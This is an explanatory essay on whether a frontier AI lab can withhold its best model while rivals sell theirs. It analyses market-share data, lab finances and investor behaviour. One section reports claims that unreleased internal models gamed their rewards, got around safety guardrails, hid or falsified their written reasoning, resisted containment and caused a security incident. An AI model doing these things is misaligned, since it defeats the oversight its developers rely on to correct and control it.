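# Can one AI lab hold back its best model while rivals release theirs?

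## Withholding a model, and the argument that rivals prevent it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write text and code, solve problems in mathematics and science, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few companies can build them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Big Technology's summer 2026 newsletter essay *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* adds Google, Meta, SpaceX and Chinese developers, and says there may be "five, six, or seven" top labs.

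OpenAI and Anthropic are closed labs, which means they sell access to the frontier models they train but do not publish the weights. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone would need them to run a copy of the model. Customers send requests to the company's computers through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other firms build the model into their own software.

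Under this arrangement, a closed lab doesn't have to sell its best model. It can use the model internally and offer the public a weaker one. People often argue that competition prevents this, because rivals would release equally good models and take the lab's customers, then its researchers and funding. The strength of this argument depends partly on what "withholding" and "release" mean, and people use both words loosely.

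### From training to public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company statement of November 2026, divides a new model's path to the public into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the developers keep the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* that a July incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, showed that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models.

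In internal deployment, a lab makes a model available only to its own people. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, give this as the usual definition but prefer a broader one, which covers any model that does "privileged" work inside a lab, even if outsiders can buy the same model. The narrower sense fits here because the question is about models that outsiders can't buy. They list AI research and engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research, and maintaining the lab's infrastructure as privileged work. So a lab already benefits from a model it deploys internally, and may use it to help build the next one (AI R&D automation).

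Internal use is also harder to follow from outside than public use. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), staff may run a different configuration of the model with more access to company systems. Internal deployment also lacks the outside check that a public product gets when people notice it misbehaving, which often leads the company to improve it.

In a limited release, a lab gives a model to a few selected outsiders before releasing it to the public, or instead of doing so. *Release tension* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model only to an invited group of companies, and that a week later OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking skills for vetted users. A lab can also combine limited and public release for a single model. When OpenAI announced in September that it would soon release its Astra model broadly,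 it kept the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A model is publicly released if more or less anyone can pay to use it. Nardo (2026) uses this definition in *Model access for third-parties*, so a private arrangement with a drug company such as Pfizer would not count.

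The internal–public gap is how far a lab's best internal model is ahead of its best publicly available one. It can be measured in months of progress or in capability, such as test scores. Nardo guesses that the lag is three to six months, and points out that the same number of months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

### Testing, pausing and publishing weights

A lab withholds a model when it uses the finished model internally but does not offer it to the public. Three other situations can be mistaken for withholding.

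One reason a lab holds back a model is ordinary testing. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini each spent months inside the lab before release while their developers checked them for safety, measured their capabilities and refined them. Nardo separates this "deployment lag", where the public gets the model late, from "non-release", where the public never gets it. The first can shade into the second. A lab that keeps adding tests while its engineers use the model every day is withholding it, though an outsider would struggle to tell when testing became withholding. The pressure from a rival selling a better product is much the same in either case.

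Pausing development differs from withholding a finished model, because a lab that pauses risks falling behind in what it can build, while a lab that only withholds keeps building. In late September 2026 OpenAI did both within about a week. It stopped training its most advanced models until it was confident of having additional safeguards. Then it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already built. Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

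Some critics worry that withholding a model widens the gap between the systems a lab uses internally and those available to the public. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, advises against delaying a public release unless the lab also slows its development and internal use. Otherwise, a few people inside the company work with systems that everyone else has had no chance to understand.

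Here "release" means selling access to a model, which is different from publishing its weights. *Beyond Release* (2025) notes that earlier work defines the term as making a model's components, including its weights, available. A lab that sells access can switch it off, raise the price or add a filter next week, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Open-weight models still matter to the argument because they are the outside option, which buyers use if they choose none of the leading closed labs. OpenAI and Anthropic, though fierce rivals, were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that closed labs stand to gain if those models come under more scrutiny.

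### The unreleased models of late 2026

On 24 November 2026, the news outlet Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have put on sale, and both have struggled to make those models safe enough for the public. In internal tests, the models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

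Insiders call the unreleased models "far more powerful" but don't quantify the difference. Some public evidence supports them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models were also responsible for the Hugging Face hack.

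The sources gave Mills two technical reasons for the difficulty. First, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards success, also teaches the model to game the reward, sometimes by getting around safety guardrails. Second, the written reasoning that researchers used to read for warning signs has become less trustworthy, because the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version.

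Staff at both companies, and researchers elsewhere, have therefore been debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some would also stop training new ones, while others think the control problem can be fixed. Under one proposed compromise, the labs would keep their strongest models to themselves and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. This does not satisfy the most worried researchers, who consider even internal use seriously risky, according to a Greek account of the Axios story by Πανούσης (2026), *Τρομακτική προειδοποίηση από εργαζομένους της ΟpenAI και Αnthropic για τα νέα μοντέλα*.

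In their replies, neither company promised to release its stronger models or to keep them internal. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed pre-training, the first large phase of training, for a recent model to improve security. The clearest statement came earlier, in the summer, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea of hoarding the best models. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," Altman said, as Big Technology reported.

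For now, two rivals are each holding something back. Employees who know the risks told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety. The argument from competition adds to this fear, because it implies that even executives who wanted to hold back could not do so for long.

### The argument in four premises

People rarely write the argument out in full. Its parts are these:

1. Buyers move quickly to the best public model.
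2. A lab needs their money, and the researchers and investors that success attracts, to stay at the frontier.
3. Using the model internally does not make up the loss.
4. At least one rival has a comparable model and will release it.

Therefore no lab can withhold a model alone.

Suppose a lab finishes a very strong model and doesn't release it. A rival with a similar model starts selling it (premise 4), and the first lab's customers start to leave (premise 1). The first lab loses some of the money that pays for computing power, and then some of the researchers and investors who like to be on the winning side (premise 2). Its engineers get more done with the withheld model, but not enough to make up for these losses (premise 3). After a while, the lab no longer has a frontier model to withhold. Its managers can foresee this, so they release the model. This pressure is called release competition.

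The argument fails if any of its premises is false. Premise 3 is the one people most often leave unstated, and it is far from obvious. AI Frontiers asks why a company would sell an automated AI researcher to the competitors it is trying to beat. Premise 2 may hold for some labs and not others, since Big Technology describes the AI efforts of Google, Meta and SpaceX as "profit-insensitive".

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back from the public. The company later said it did so to use the model for safety research. OpenAI was then considering a chat assistant for March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. The episode is a good example of premise 4, except that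 OpenAI acted because it suspected Anthropic was about to release its model.

OpenAI now makes a version of the argument itself. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI statement of 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on AI capability that all labs would share. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they argued partly that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors. They had development in mind more than release, and holding back one has different drawbacks from holding back the other.

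### Something competitive, or the best?

"No lab can withhold alone" can mean that a lab must release something competitive, or that it must release its best model. The first claim is much weaker, and the premises as they stand support only that one.

Suppose a lab sells a model that scores 70 on a single scale of capability and uses one internally that scores 100. Its rival, which has also been selling a 70, now releases an 80. If buyers go to the best public model, the first lab soon needs to sell one that scores about 80, but it doesn't need to release the 100. It could sell an earlier version, or the 100 with some abilities blocked. It could also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to make a smaller, cheaper model that scores 80. It would then match its rival's public model while keeping an internal model that scores 20 points higher.

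The rival could force the first lab to release its 100 only by selling a 100 of its own. The conclusion therefore depends on what "comparable" means in premise 4. If it means comparable to what the first lab *sells*, only the weak conclusion follows. The strong conclusion requires a rival that has a model comparable to the best one the first lab *has*, and that will sell it. But the rival is under the same pressure as every other lab to match the market, which stands at 80. The four premises give no reason for it to sell a 100.

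Two readers in the discussion under Nardo's post each took one of the two readings, and both can be right. One could not see how AI companies would keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The other replied that companies could keep releasing better models, using more tuning and distillation to make their products better and cheaper, while no longer giving outsiders the largest model from the newest training run.

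A lab might also use its best model to make products for sale without selling access to the model itself. Big Technology describes a scenario in which labs use their strongest systems to build software that competitors can't match, and stop offering those systems through the API. Customers could use the software but couldn't query the model directly. This still counts as withholding under the definition above. The labs would earn money from the software, but the essay predicts that the move would also "demolish" their API revenue.

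Mills describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing hard for customers with the models they sell, while each holds a much stronger model it has not released. This situation fits the weak conclusion but is hard to reconcile with the strong one while it lasts. It may be temporary, with the stronger models only delayed.

### Three exceptions

Even the weak conclusion depends on a rival that can release and does. Premise 4 can fail in three ways.

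The labs might withhold jointly, meaning that every lab able to release a model of a given strength holds it back, either by agreement or because each prefers to. A lab deviates if it releases its model while the others hold theirs back, and each additional lab at the frontier is another that could deviate.

A government might forbid or delay the release of any model above some threshold, which would hold rivals back even if they were still eager to release theirs. This works only where the rules apply, and some of the competing developers are in China.

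Or a lab may have no rival with a comparable model. A lab's lead is how far its best internal model is ahead of a rival's best internal model, which is different from the internal–public gap. Two labs can each have a wide gap and no lead over the other, and the Axios report leaves open whether OpenAI and Anthropic are in that position now. A lab with a large enough lead could withhold its best model without anyone's agreement until a rival caught up.

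## What a lab loses in sales when only its rivals release

Premise 1, that buyers move quickly to the best public model, is the easiest of the four to check because OpenRouter, a large marketplace, publishes data on which models its customers use. OpenRouter resells access to models from nearly every developer through a single API, so a customer can switch from Claude to Gemini by changing one line of text. Customers pay the developer's list price plus a small fee.

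Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, reconstructed a weekly record of the price, capability and usage of each model sold on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. They measured usage by the number of tokens a model processed, which are the word fragments labs use to bill customers. They measured capability by combining many benchmark tests into a single scale. One unit on that scale is a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a model on sale from the average one.

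Each release can be treated as a separate product, called a version. A version's weights never change, so it answers a question as well a year after its release as on its first day. If customers leave it, they have probably found something better.

### How quickly a version loses its market

Zhang and colleagues followed 62 frontier versions, meaning versions in the top tenth for capability when they went on sale. They measured the decline in each version's share of OpenRouter's revenue from four weeks after launch, to give customers time to adopt the new model. The median version lost half its share in the next twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks, and 96 percent in a year. List prices barely changed over that period.

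Customers also adopt new models quickly. The study covers 277 applications, such as coding assistants, that other firms build on these models. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of arriving on OpenRouter, and coding applications usually adopted it in the same week.

The researchers tracked which models gained each week to find out where the lost share went. Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of what a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 10 to 14 percent, and price changes explain almost none of the loss. This breakdown covers only the 28 versions still on sale after a year, and it depends on some modelling choices. If customers prefer to stay with a developer they already know, the part taken by the developer's own newer versions rises to about a third. In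 the least favourable variant, the rivals' part falls to about half.

Individual launches are much less informative. Over its life a flagship model faced between 48 and 74 rival releases of similar or greater strength, more than one every two weeks, so there are few quiet months to compare with busy ones. In those quiet months, versions lost share about as fast as they did after a rival's launch. They also didn't lose more when the new rival was stronger, but launches overlap so much that it is hard to conclude anything from that.

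An earlier study of OpenRouter, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found less switching between labs after three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, but usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight DeepSeek and Llama models showed no obvious change. Two new Gemini models gained users quickly without visibly taking them from other models.

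The studies disagree partly because Fradkin measured amounts of usage, while Zhang and colleagues measured shares. OpenRouter's daily volume grew about fivefold between January and April 2025, so a model whose usage stayed flat would have lost about four fifths of its share even if it kept every customer.

Fradkin's other finding is harder to reconcile with premise 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9 percent on a coding benchmark where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4, and it cost less than half as much, but Claude was still the most-used model in two popular coding applications. Both applications used several models at once, so their users evidently did not think one model was best for everything. "Best" in premise 1 therefore has to mean best for a particular buyer's work, which benchmark scores only partly measure.

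### From capability to market share

To predict what a lab would lose by falling behind, Zhang and colleagues use a standard economic tool called a logit demand model. In this model, each buyer gives every option a score. The score rises with capability, falls with price, and includes a random element for tastes and needs that nobody measured. The buyer picks the option with the highest score. With many buyers, and with price and other features held equal, the market share *s* of option *i* is

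*s*ᵢ = e^(θ*k*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(θ*k*ⱼ)

where *k* is an option's capability and the sum runs over everything on offer, including the outside option. The coefficient θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability. If θ were zero, they would ignore it and every option would get the same share. If θ were enormous, the best model would take the whole market.

The estimate is 2.74 per standard deviation, so if a model improves by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same, its odds of being chosen become e^2.74, or about 15, times as high.

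Near the end of the estimation period, the market was split roughly among three equal labs with 27 percent each and the outside option with 19 percent. If one lab moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, or about three and a half months of progress at the frontier, its odds rise by a factor of e^(2.74 × 0.3), or 2.3. They were 27 to 73 and are now about 61 to 73, which gives the lab 46 percent of the market. If it falls 0.3 standard deviations behind instead, its odds drop to about 12 to 73 and its share to 14 percent.

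The coefficient held up in a fairly demanding test. Zhang and colleagues used data up to May 2025 to estimate how sensitive buyers were to capability in each of OpenRouter's twelve usage categories, such as programming, law and translation. They then used these estimates to predict how fast later versions would lose share, and on average the predictions were about right. The coefficient for the whole platform fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards, but that makes little difference to the examples here.

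### A lab that freezes its public model

A model version loses its market within months, but a lab that keeps releasing new versions can keep the largest revenue for years. Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, with a share that ranged from a third to two thirds. It released 8 of the 30 frontier versions in that period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80 percent of paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic launched its successor.

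Suppose a lab with 27 percent of the market stops replacing its public model, while every alternative improves by 1.03 standard deviations a year, the rate at which the frontier has advanced. After three months, the lab's model is about a quarter of a standard deviation behind, and the formula gives it an eventual market share of about 15 percent. That eventual share drops to 8 percent after six months and 2 percent after twelve.

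These are long-run shares, which the lab would reach if every customer had time to react to the current gap. Customers react slowly because they have to test a new model on their own work and adapt their software to it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version's share moves only about 12 percent of the way to its long-run level each week. At that speed, the lab's share in the example would be about 20 percent after three months, 12 percent after six and 3 percent after twelve. The slow reaction delays the lab's losses by about seven weeks.

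All of this assumes the lab releases nothing new. A lab that withholds its best model but keeps improving the one it sells would lose sales only to the extent that its public model falls behind its rivals' models.

If every closed lab froze its public model at the same time, each would at first lose share about a quarter as fast as a lab that froze alone, and only to open-weight models. Most of the early pressure on a lab that freezes alone therefore comes from the other closed labs.

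The lab could try to keep its customers by cutting prices, but the cut it would need depends on how sensitive buyers are to price. Zhang and colleagues couldn't estimate this precisely, and their estimates run from 0.69 to about 2 on the scale where capability has a coefficient of 2.74. To make up for a capability gap of 0.3 standard deviations, the lab would need to cut its price by a third if the highest estimate is right and by 70 percent if the lowest is. After a year without a release, it would need to cut its price by at least three quarters.

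*State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also suggests that discounts do little to increase usage. Across models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. That comparison probably understates the effect of a price cut, since cheaper models tend to be weaker.

Open-weight models limit what the lab could charge anyway. Over the period Zhang and colleagues used for their estimates, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model narrowed from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. At the frontier's usual pace, 0.39 is about four and a half months of progress. A lab that stopped releasing better models would soon be selling something buyers could get elsewhere for much less.

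Buyers on OpenRouter have moved a lot of work to cheap models. Closed models processed about 80 percent of the platform's tokens in mid-2025, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American labs processed 23 percent, although their total usage was still rising.

Premise 1 does better as a claim about where the money goes than about where most of the work goes. These buyers were leaving the best models, which seems to contradict the premise, but token counts are a poor guide to spending. *State of AI* describes a split market in which open models get high-volume, low-value work and closed models get the tasks that people will pay more for. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found something similar among American businesses, which put 69.5 percent of their AI spending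 in October 2026 into the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Customers who are slower to leave

OpenRouter's customers chose a marketplace built for switching between models. Its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or another lab's own app. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect large companies to switch more slowly.

Even on OpenRouter, how long customers stay with a model depends on what they use it for. In programming, a frontier version lost half its share of usage in nine weeks. In finance this took 19 weeks, in role-play 29 and in health 38. In translation its share did not decline over the first year, so premise 1 looks false there. The share may have held up because customers were still adopting the model for translation while programmers were already dropping it.

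Programming is also where a lab that withholds its best model has the most revenue to lose. Kharazian, who works at the corporate card and bill payment company Ramp, reports that engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of customers' October AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. One percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the biggest buyers switch soonest, because a better or cheaper model repays their testing costs within weeks.

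Contracts don't hold these customers for long. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, according to the prospectus it filed in October to sell shares to the public. Many of them can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. By June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than the $16.28 billion it earned in the first half of the year.

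Many firms also already have a second supplier. In Ramp's October data, 44.8 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, but only 56.8 percent paid for any AI. So at least 28.6 percent of businesses, or half of those that buy AI, paid both. These firms can move work from one lab to the other without signing anything. Some deliberately stay able to switch. Business leaders told Axios, for *AI's endless game of thrones*, that their IT teams avoid long commitments so that they can change suppliers when another lab takes the lead.

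Ramp's figures for 2026 show some movement between labs after new releases. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers in the spring, with 41 percent to OpenAI's 39 in May. Over the summer, OpenAI began growing faster after it released GPT-5.6 Sol (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). Anthropic's flagship, Claude Fable 5, gained less ground than expected (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*). Kharazian blamed its price and its data-retention rules, so these buyers cared about more than capability.

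But the shares themselves hardly changed, from about 44 and 40 percent in July to within a percentage point of those figures in October. Businesses may be loyal, or the measure may miss changes in spending because it counts any firm that pays a lab anything. A firm that moved nine tenths of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI would still count as a customer of both. Technology companies are also overrepresented among Ramp's customers, and many very large firms use other payment providers.

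Some technical obstacles do slow switching. AI providers store the text of a conversation they have processed and charge much less to read it again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports a test with two low-cost Chinese models, in which a new provider charged 13 times as much to take over a 10,000-token conversation as the old one charged to continue it, and 26 times as much at 200,000 tokens. This makes it more expensive to switch in the middle of a job. It shouldn't matter for the next job, which starts from nothing with either provider.

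Stored data may keep customers for longer. A business that keeps its files and its AI agents' memories on one provider's servers has to export them before it can leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that switching can therefore get harder even as token prices fall.

A lab's agent platform, the software that businesses use to run AI agents, could also delay customers' departure, though more for some labs than others. In an August 2026 survey, 69 percent of the 75 firms that used OpenAI's agent platform had made it their main one, compared with 38 percent of the 45 firms that used Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The samples are small, but they suggest that OpenAI could go longer than Anthropic without updating its public model before its business customers left.

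There is much less evidence about consumers. Axios credits Google with taking consumer business from OpenAI after its Gemini models pulled ahead, but gives no figures. Zhang and colleagues point out that labs usually switch their own apps to a new model on the day they release it, so an old version loses its consumer traffic at least as fast as it does on OpenRouter. But those people are still using the same company's app, so this doesn't show how quickly a lab that released nothing would lose consumers to its rivals. It would lose them only when they bothered to try another app, which could take much longer than a programmer takes to change one line of text.

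### When a falling share means falling revenue

A lab pays its bills with revenue, which can grow while its market share falls. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls this period a rough patch for the company, when customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people.

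The same thing happened to individual versions on OpenRouter. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median earned only 8 percent less than after its launch, because total spending on the platform had grown twelvefold. But OpenRouter has grown unusually fast. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

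The table below applies the same calculation to the lab that freezes its public model. It starts from the lab's share after slow migration (20, 12 and 3 percent) and shows the lab's revenue as a percentage of what it earned before the freeze. In the middle column, the market triples in a year, about as fast as OpenAI's revenue has been growing in Zhang and colleagues' data. In the right-hand column, the market grows by 1.65 percent a month, the increase in business spending on AI that Kharazian reported for October 2026.

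| Months since the freeze | Revenue if the market triples in a year | Revenue if the market grows 1.65% a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 98 | 78 |
| 6 | 74 | 47 |
| 12 | 35 | 14 |

In the faster market, the lab could go three months without updating its public model and lose very little revenue. In the slower one, it would lose more than a fifth of its revenue in three months and more than half in six. Both columns assume that customers switch models as readily as OpenRouter's do, so a lab with many consumers or locked-in business customers would probably lose less.

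Anthropic's growth was slow for one month, and Mowshowitz expects it to pick up again by the end of the year. But the company has committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing power in the coming years, according to Kahn, and must pay much of that regardless of how much its customers use.

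## Whether a lab needs to release to keep its researchers and investors

A lab that loses sales can stay at the frontier if it finds the money elsewhere. It can spend its savings, raise more from investors or, if it belongs to a larger company, use that company's profits. Premise 2 is that these sources won't be enough for long, because investors and researchers leave labs that are falling behind. Good figures are available on funding, but the evidence about researchers is mostly anecdotal.

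### How long the cash lasts

Take an invented lab with $60 billion in cash and costs of $80 billion a year. If it earns $40 billion a year, it has to find another $40 billion, and its cash lasts 18 months. If its revenue drops to $10 billion, the shortfall grows to $70 billion and the cash lasts about 10 months. In general:

months of cash = 12 × cash / (yearly costs − yearly revenue)

Revenue would take time to drop that far. If it fell by more than half in six months, as it did for the lab that froze its public model in a slowly growing market, the cash would last about a year.

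Costs might fall too. Suppose half of the $80 billion pays for serving customers and shrinks in line with sales. When revenue drops by three quarters, the cost of serving customers drops from $40 billion to $10 billion. The shortfall is $40 billion again, and the cash lasts 18 months, as it did before the lab lost any sales. The shortfall stays the same because the lab made no profit on the sales it lost. A lab with better margins would lose more, and so would one that had signed contracts for computing power it could no longer use.

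### What OpenAI and Anthropic can afford

Anthropic's revenue covers nearly all of its costs. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its revenue covered less than half of its roughly $21 billion in costs. The comparison is rough because the two companies count sales through partners differently and OpenAI's adjusted figure leaves out some expenses.

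In 2025, OpenAI's sales covered less than a third of its research and development costs, after the direct costs of providing the service. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026) gives revenue of about $13 billion, direct costs of $7.5 billion, and research and development costs of $19.2 billion. That left about $5.5 billion from sales to spend on research and development. Investors had to cover most of the rest, so for OpenAI, premise 2 is mainly a claim about investors.

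Both companies have large reserves. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. It then raised about $91.6 billion before fees in its Nasdaq listing on 19 November, and $26.0 billion more by selling shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other suppliers (Anthropic, 2026). If its costs stayed at their third-quarter level, the total of about $264 billion would pay them for more than three and a half years, even with no revenue.

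Anthropic's costs will rise. Nolan reports that the company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is more than three times its reserves. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that 70 percent of its contracts for computing power, by value, are non-cancelable. A long freeze on releases would leave Anthropic paying for computers it had reserved partly for customers. It could use them for research instead, but it would still have to find the money to pay for them.

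OpenAI has less room. It had about $25 billion in cash at the end of 2025 and raised $122 billion early in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that it raised another $11 billion in the autumn, in the first part of a new round. The company expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). On these figures, it would start 2027 with at most $113 billion, or less if investors pay in instalments. That money would last nearly three years at the rate expected for 2027, or about 21 months if OpenAI also lost $25 billion a year in sales and cut no costs.

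So either company could probably afford to delay a model for several months. Delaying it for years would be much harder, because both have planned their spending around sales that keep growing.

### Whether investors would stay

Investors in a lab are paying for a share of its future profits, so a lab that loses customers should find it harder to raise money. What happened to OpenAI after it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in late September is consistent with this. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its results for the quarter were nearly 20 percent below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). By early December it had reduced its fundraising target to $20 billion (Radar Digital, *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026*, 2026). But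 OpenAI had also cut its prices, which can hold revenue down, and was using up cash faster than it had forecast, so the delay may have had little to do with its flat revenue or lower fundraising target.

Anthropic's fundraising in spring 2026 is a better test, and it counts against the strong form of the argument. On 28 May, weeks after limiting Claude Mythos to invited companies, Anthropic announced $65 billion of new investment at a valuation of $965 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that Mythos was still not widely available when Anthropic first filed to list its shares. Investors had little reason to mind, because Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent that quarter on the models it did sell. Mythos may even have helped Anthropic raise money, since investors knew about it and could expect Anthropic to profit from it later.

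These investors wanted growing sales, which Anthropic could provide without selling its best model to everyone. This supports the claim that a lab has to release something competitive, but not that it has to release its best model.

### What a public listing changes

A stock market listing gives a lab a lot of money at once and makes it easier to raise more. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's initial proceeds were a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

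A listed company also has to publish its results every quarter, so a fall in sales soon becomes public and can lower the share price the same day. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares and reduces the value of the shares that staff hold.

Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't easily force the company to release a model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders as a whole. The suppliers that bought shares privately have almost no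 voting rights.

This protects managers who want to withhold a model but gives them no reason to do so. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also points out that the founders and employees, who both own a great deal of stock, can together overrule the trust.

### Labs that don't depend on sales

Safe Superintelligence is the best-known lab to raise money without a product. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without selling anything else first. In September 2024, Reuters reported that the company had raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation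 of $32 billion. When Sutskever spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, the company had raised about $3 billion in total and still had no product.

This shows that investors will pay for research alone if they trust the person leading it, but not that they will pay what frontier AI development costs. Anthropic now spends $3 billion in a little over two weeks. Sutskever answered that other labs use much of their computing power and staff on products, so the gap in research is smaller than it looks. That is true, but OpenAI spent more than six times as much on research and development in 2025 alone as Safe Superintelligence had ever raised.

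Sutskever also told Patel that the plan might change, because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because people need to see powerful AI in use to understand it. He said that even a lab going straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. Neither reason involves his investors or staff losing patience, so a change of plan for these reasons wouldn't support premise 2.

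Labs inside large companies have more dependable funding. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, most of it from advertising. It could pay for an AI lab that sold nothing, and for a while it came close to doing so with chatbots.

### Google and LaMDA

Researchers have two reasons to prefer a lab that releases its models. Many want people to use what they build, and much of their pay comes as shares, which are worth more if the lab succeeds. Google is the standard example of a company that lost researchers because it wouldn't release their work, in this case a chatbot called LaMDA.

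Noam Shazeer, a Google engineer, co-wrote with seven others the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In January 2020 his fellow engineer Daniel De Freitas and other colleagues at Google described a chatbot called Meena, and Shazeer later helped develop its successor, LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that the two had pressed Google to let the public use the chatbot, but executives refused more than once because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, personally asked them to stay but didn't promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022.

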